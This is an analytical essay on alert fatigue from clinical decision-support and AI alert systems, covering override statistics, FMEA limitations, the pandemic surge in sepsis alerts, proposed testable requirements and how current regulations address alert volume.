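*The Deeper Causes Behind Alert Fatigue in Automated Systems* (Thomas, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a set of slides on the same project, reports that the software raised 10 million alerts in 30 days. The override rate was 85% by one count and 92% by another. The higher figure includes purely informative alerts whose only button was "OK", because the software recorded a click on it as an override. A handful of rules accounted for much of the lower figure, and several of these rules were about business processes and not necessarily clinical care.

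The slides nevertheless treat all the overridden alerts as nuisance alerts, and claim that a nuisance rate above about 10–30% is often worse than having no alerts. The upper figure may come from the 2007 synthesis by Wickens and Dixon, which the slides cite. If so, it's a misreading, because the limit in that synthesis doesn't apply to the share of alerts that are false.

Better feedback would include response times, the reasons for overrides, and what happened to patients after clinicians dismissed an alert. The hospital should record when a clinician assessed the patient, since closing a pop-up takes a second and is little evidence of an assessment. It should also report the slowest tenth of responses to true alerts, because the median can be short even when some responses are long delayed.

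Thomas and colleagues recommend replacing a lone "OK" button with "Accept" and "Ignore" buttons, and asking clinicians why they rejected an alert. But asking every time would add to the burden. If giving a reason took five seconds, explaining 8.5 million overrides a month would take about 11,800 hours of staff time. Asking after one override in 50 would take about 240 hours and still produce 170,000 answers.

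Outcomes are the hardest to collect and the most useful. Suppose staff dismiss 80 of the 114 alerts in the hospital example, and four of those 80 patients deteriorate within a day. Then 95% of the dismissals were correct, but staff dismissed a quarter of the 16 true alerts. Reviewers should be careful when judging alerts that staff acted on, because treatment may prevent the deterioration and make a true alert look false.

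### The same hazard as a failure mode row

Many hospitals and manufacturers use failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) instead. As *Systems-theoretic process analysis of a CT-guided online adaptive radiation therapy system* describes it, a team maps the steps of a workflow and predicts what could go wrong at each one. The team then scores each failure for how likely it is, how severe the result would be, and how hard it is to detect. Multiplying the scores gives a risk priority number, and teams usually address the failures with the highest numbers first.

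*Towards quality management of artificial intelligence systems for medical applications* gives a worked example for a medical AI system. A faulty prediction from an unstable model scores 3 for occurrence, 8 for severity and 10 for detection, which multiply to 240. Human error in interpreting the data scores 120. Each cause has its own row, but no row covers the number of outputs.

A team could write the deterioration alert's failures like this, with illustrative scores out of ten:

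| Failure mode | Cause | Effect | Occurrence | Severity | Detection | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse dismisses a true alert | Many earlier alerts were false | Late treatment, possible death | 6 | 9 | 8 | 432 |
| Software raises a false alert | Model error | Six minutes of a nurse's time | 10 | 2 | 2 | 40 |

The team would probably start with the dismissed alert and might send nurses for training. It might never reach the false alert, although false alerts are the stated cause of the dismissal. If the ward has seven tools, the team could write seven such rows, each with a priority of 40. FMEA doesn't add rows together, so the total burden has no score.

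A calculation shows what this can hide. Suppose six tools each send a nurse four alerts a shift, and each tool raises ten true alerts a month on the ward, all for different patients. Suppose also that nurses answer 90% of true alerts in time when they get no more than ten alerts a shift, and that each further alert lowers this by two percentage points. (These rates are invented, and the real relationship is unknown.) With 24 alerts a shift, nurses answer 62% of the true ones in time.

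The hospital now adds a seventh tool, which gives each nurse four more alerts a shift, and the response rate falls to 54%. Nurses reach 5.4 of the ten patients a month whom the new tool correctly flags, so an analysis of that tool alone would show a benefit of 5.4 patients a month. But they also reach 4.8 fewer of the 60 patients flagged by the older tools, so the ward's net gain is 0.6 of a patient a month.

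An experienced FMEA team could avoid the problem by adding a row for "total alerts exceed the time available". STPA makes the omission less likely because the analyst starts with the state of the whole ward, but the VA analysis shows that it doesn't guarantee a limit on total alerts.

### The surge in sepsis alerts during the pandemic

The total number of alerts can also rise without anyone changing the software. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) counted alerts from Epic's sepsis model before and after each hospital's first COVID-19 case. The study used a threshold of 6 at every hospital and counted at most one alert per patient per day, so staff at some hospitals may have seen a different number.

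| | Patients in hospital | Alerts per day | Patients with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three weeks before the first case | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
| Two weeks after | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
| Three weeks after | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| Five weeks after | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23% |

By the third week, alerts had risen by 43% although the hospitals had 35% fewer patients. The University of Michigan paused its alerts in April 2020 after nurses complained that there were too many.

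Wong and colleagues say a higher share of patients had alerts because hospitals cancelled routine surgery and the remaining patients were sicker. They did not measure the model's accuracy, so the extra alerts could have been as accurate as the earlier ones. Even accurate alerts take time, and hospitals had designed many of their responses for bacterial sepsis, so those responses may not suit a patient with COVID-19.

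A hospital group should also track both total alerts and alerts per patient. Two weeks after the first case, the total was only 9% above its earlier level, but alerts per patient had risen by 62%. A group that reviewed its alerts after any 25% change would have started its review a week earlier if it had tracked alerts per patient instead of the total. The total still matters because it determines how much work staff have.

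### Turning the analysis into requirements

A requirement such as "avoid alert fatigue" is impossible to test. The values below are examples that a hospital would have to replace with its own:

| Requirement | Example | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on alerts per person, from all tools together | No more than 10 in at least 95% of shifts | Combine the logs of every tool |
| Minimum PPV | 20% | Reviewers judge a random sample of alerts |
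| Silent trial before launch | At least 300 alerts | Run the model with its alerts hidden from staff |
| Review when volume changes | 25% up or down for a week, in total or per patient | Apply the rule to past data |
| Named person who may switch the alert off | Within an hour, day or night | Hold an unannounced drill |

The best number for the first limit is unknown. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* cites a British study in which nurses who received more than 20 alerts a shift reported a greater loss of vigilance than those who received fewer than ten. This finding is a reasonable starting point, but the nurses were partly judging themselves, and those with more alerts may also have had sicker patients.

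The limit should hold on most shifts, not just on average. If alerts arrive independently at an average of ten a shift, about 42% of shifts will bring more than ten. At an average of six, about 4% will. The software shouldn't discard the eleventh alert, which might be the most urgent. It could send that alert to a colleague or move the least urgent alerts to a list.

A silent trial has to produce enough alerts to test whether the system meets the minimum PPV. If 66 of 300 alerts are true, the PPV is 22%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 17% to 27%, so the true value could be below the 20% minimum. A 25-bed ward with the alert rate in the hospital example would need about 105 days to produce 300 alerts, so a hospital would do better to run the trial on several wards at once. A silent trial can't show how staff will respond to alerts, so the hospital should measure that on a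 few wards before launching the alert everywhere.

The review should cover falls in alert volume as well as rises, because a sudden drop may mean the software has stopped receiving data. In a 2016 survey by Wright and colleagues, cited by Thomas and colleagues, 93% of chief medical information officers said their decision-support software had malfunctioned at least once in the past year.

The person who can switch the alert off also needs a plan for patient monitoring while it is off. Staff who have taken the absence of an alert as reassurance need to know that they can no longer rely on it, and nurses may have to check patients more often until the alert is back on.

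### What current rules ask for

ISO 14971 ranks risk controls and requires manufacturers to identify hazards and keep monitoring risks after a device goes on sale. Two standards bodies, AAMI in the United States and BSI in Britain, have published guidance on applying it to machine learning. Hagiwara and colleagues argue that the standard focuses on risks that directly harm patients, and that the guidance concentrates on robustness, fairness and data quality. Their reading of the standard may be slightly too narrow, because it also requires manufacturers to consider foreseeable sequences of events, such as a nurse dismissing a true alert after many false ones.

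In England, the NHS standard DCB0129 applies to manufacturers of health software and DCB0160 to the organisations that use it. Both require a hazard log, a safety case and a clinician responsible for safety. A limit on the total number of alerts from all tools belongs mainly under DCB0160, because a manufacturer doesn't know what else a ward has installed.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) revised its guidance on decision-support software in January 2026. The guidance mainly concerns which products count as medical devices and doesn't limit how many alerts a ward may receive. Thomas and colleagues found no apparent US government requirement for the vendor or the VA to do a hazard analysis of decision-support software before the software is used.

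Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of the tendency to trust it too much, disregard its output and stop it. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the high-risk duties now apply from 2 December 2027, or from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. These products include many medical devices.

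Article 14 of the EU AI Act warns against trusting an AI system too much, but staff with alert fatigue often trust it too little. A nurse who closes every alert without reading it can disregard the system's output, but is not overseeing the system effectively. A hospital could therefore give staff all the powers in Article 14 and still have an unsafe number of alerts.

### The objection that limits hide misses

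A critic could object that these limits make a hospital look safer while more patients die. The easiest way to meet a limit on alerts or a minimum PPV is to raise the threshold, which doubled the number of missed patients in the earlier comparison of two thresholds. Staff notice unnecessary alerts, but missed patients don't appear in the alert log.

The objection is a good reason not to use these limits alone. A hospital should also set a minimum sensitivity and measure it from patients' records, starting with everyone who died unexpectedly, had a cardiac arrest or moved to intensive care. Reviewers would count the patients whom the software never flagged together with those whose alerts staff dismissed or answered too late. This would reveal a threshold that is too high or so low that staff no longer keep up with the alerts.

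Hospitals can also test the removal of an alert before relying on it. The software can keep recording the alerts it no longer shows, and reviewers can check what happened to the patients they concerned. *Physicians' Perspectives on Prescription Alerts* claims that hospitals can reduce the number of alerts without compromising safety. The prescribing results described earlier support this, but only for alerts that the hospital already considered non-critical. Removing alerts about deteriorating patients is riskier and needs its own test.

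Sometimes no threshold will satisfy both the limit on alerts and the minimum sensitivity. In that case, the hospital shouldn't launch the alert until it has a better model, more staff to answer the alerts, or fewer alerts from its other tools.
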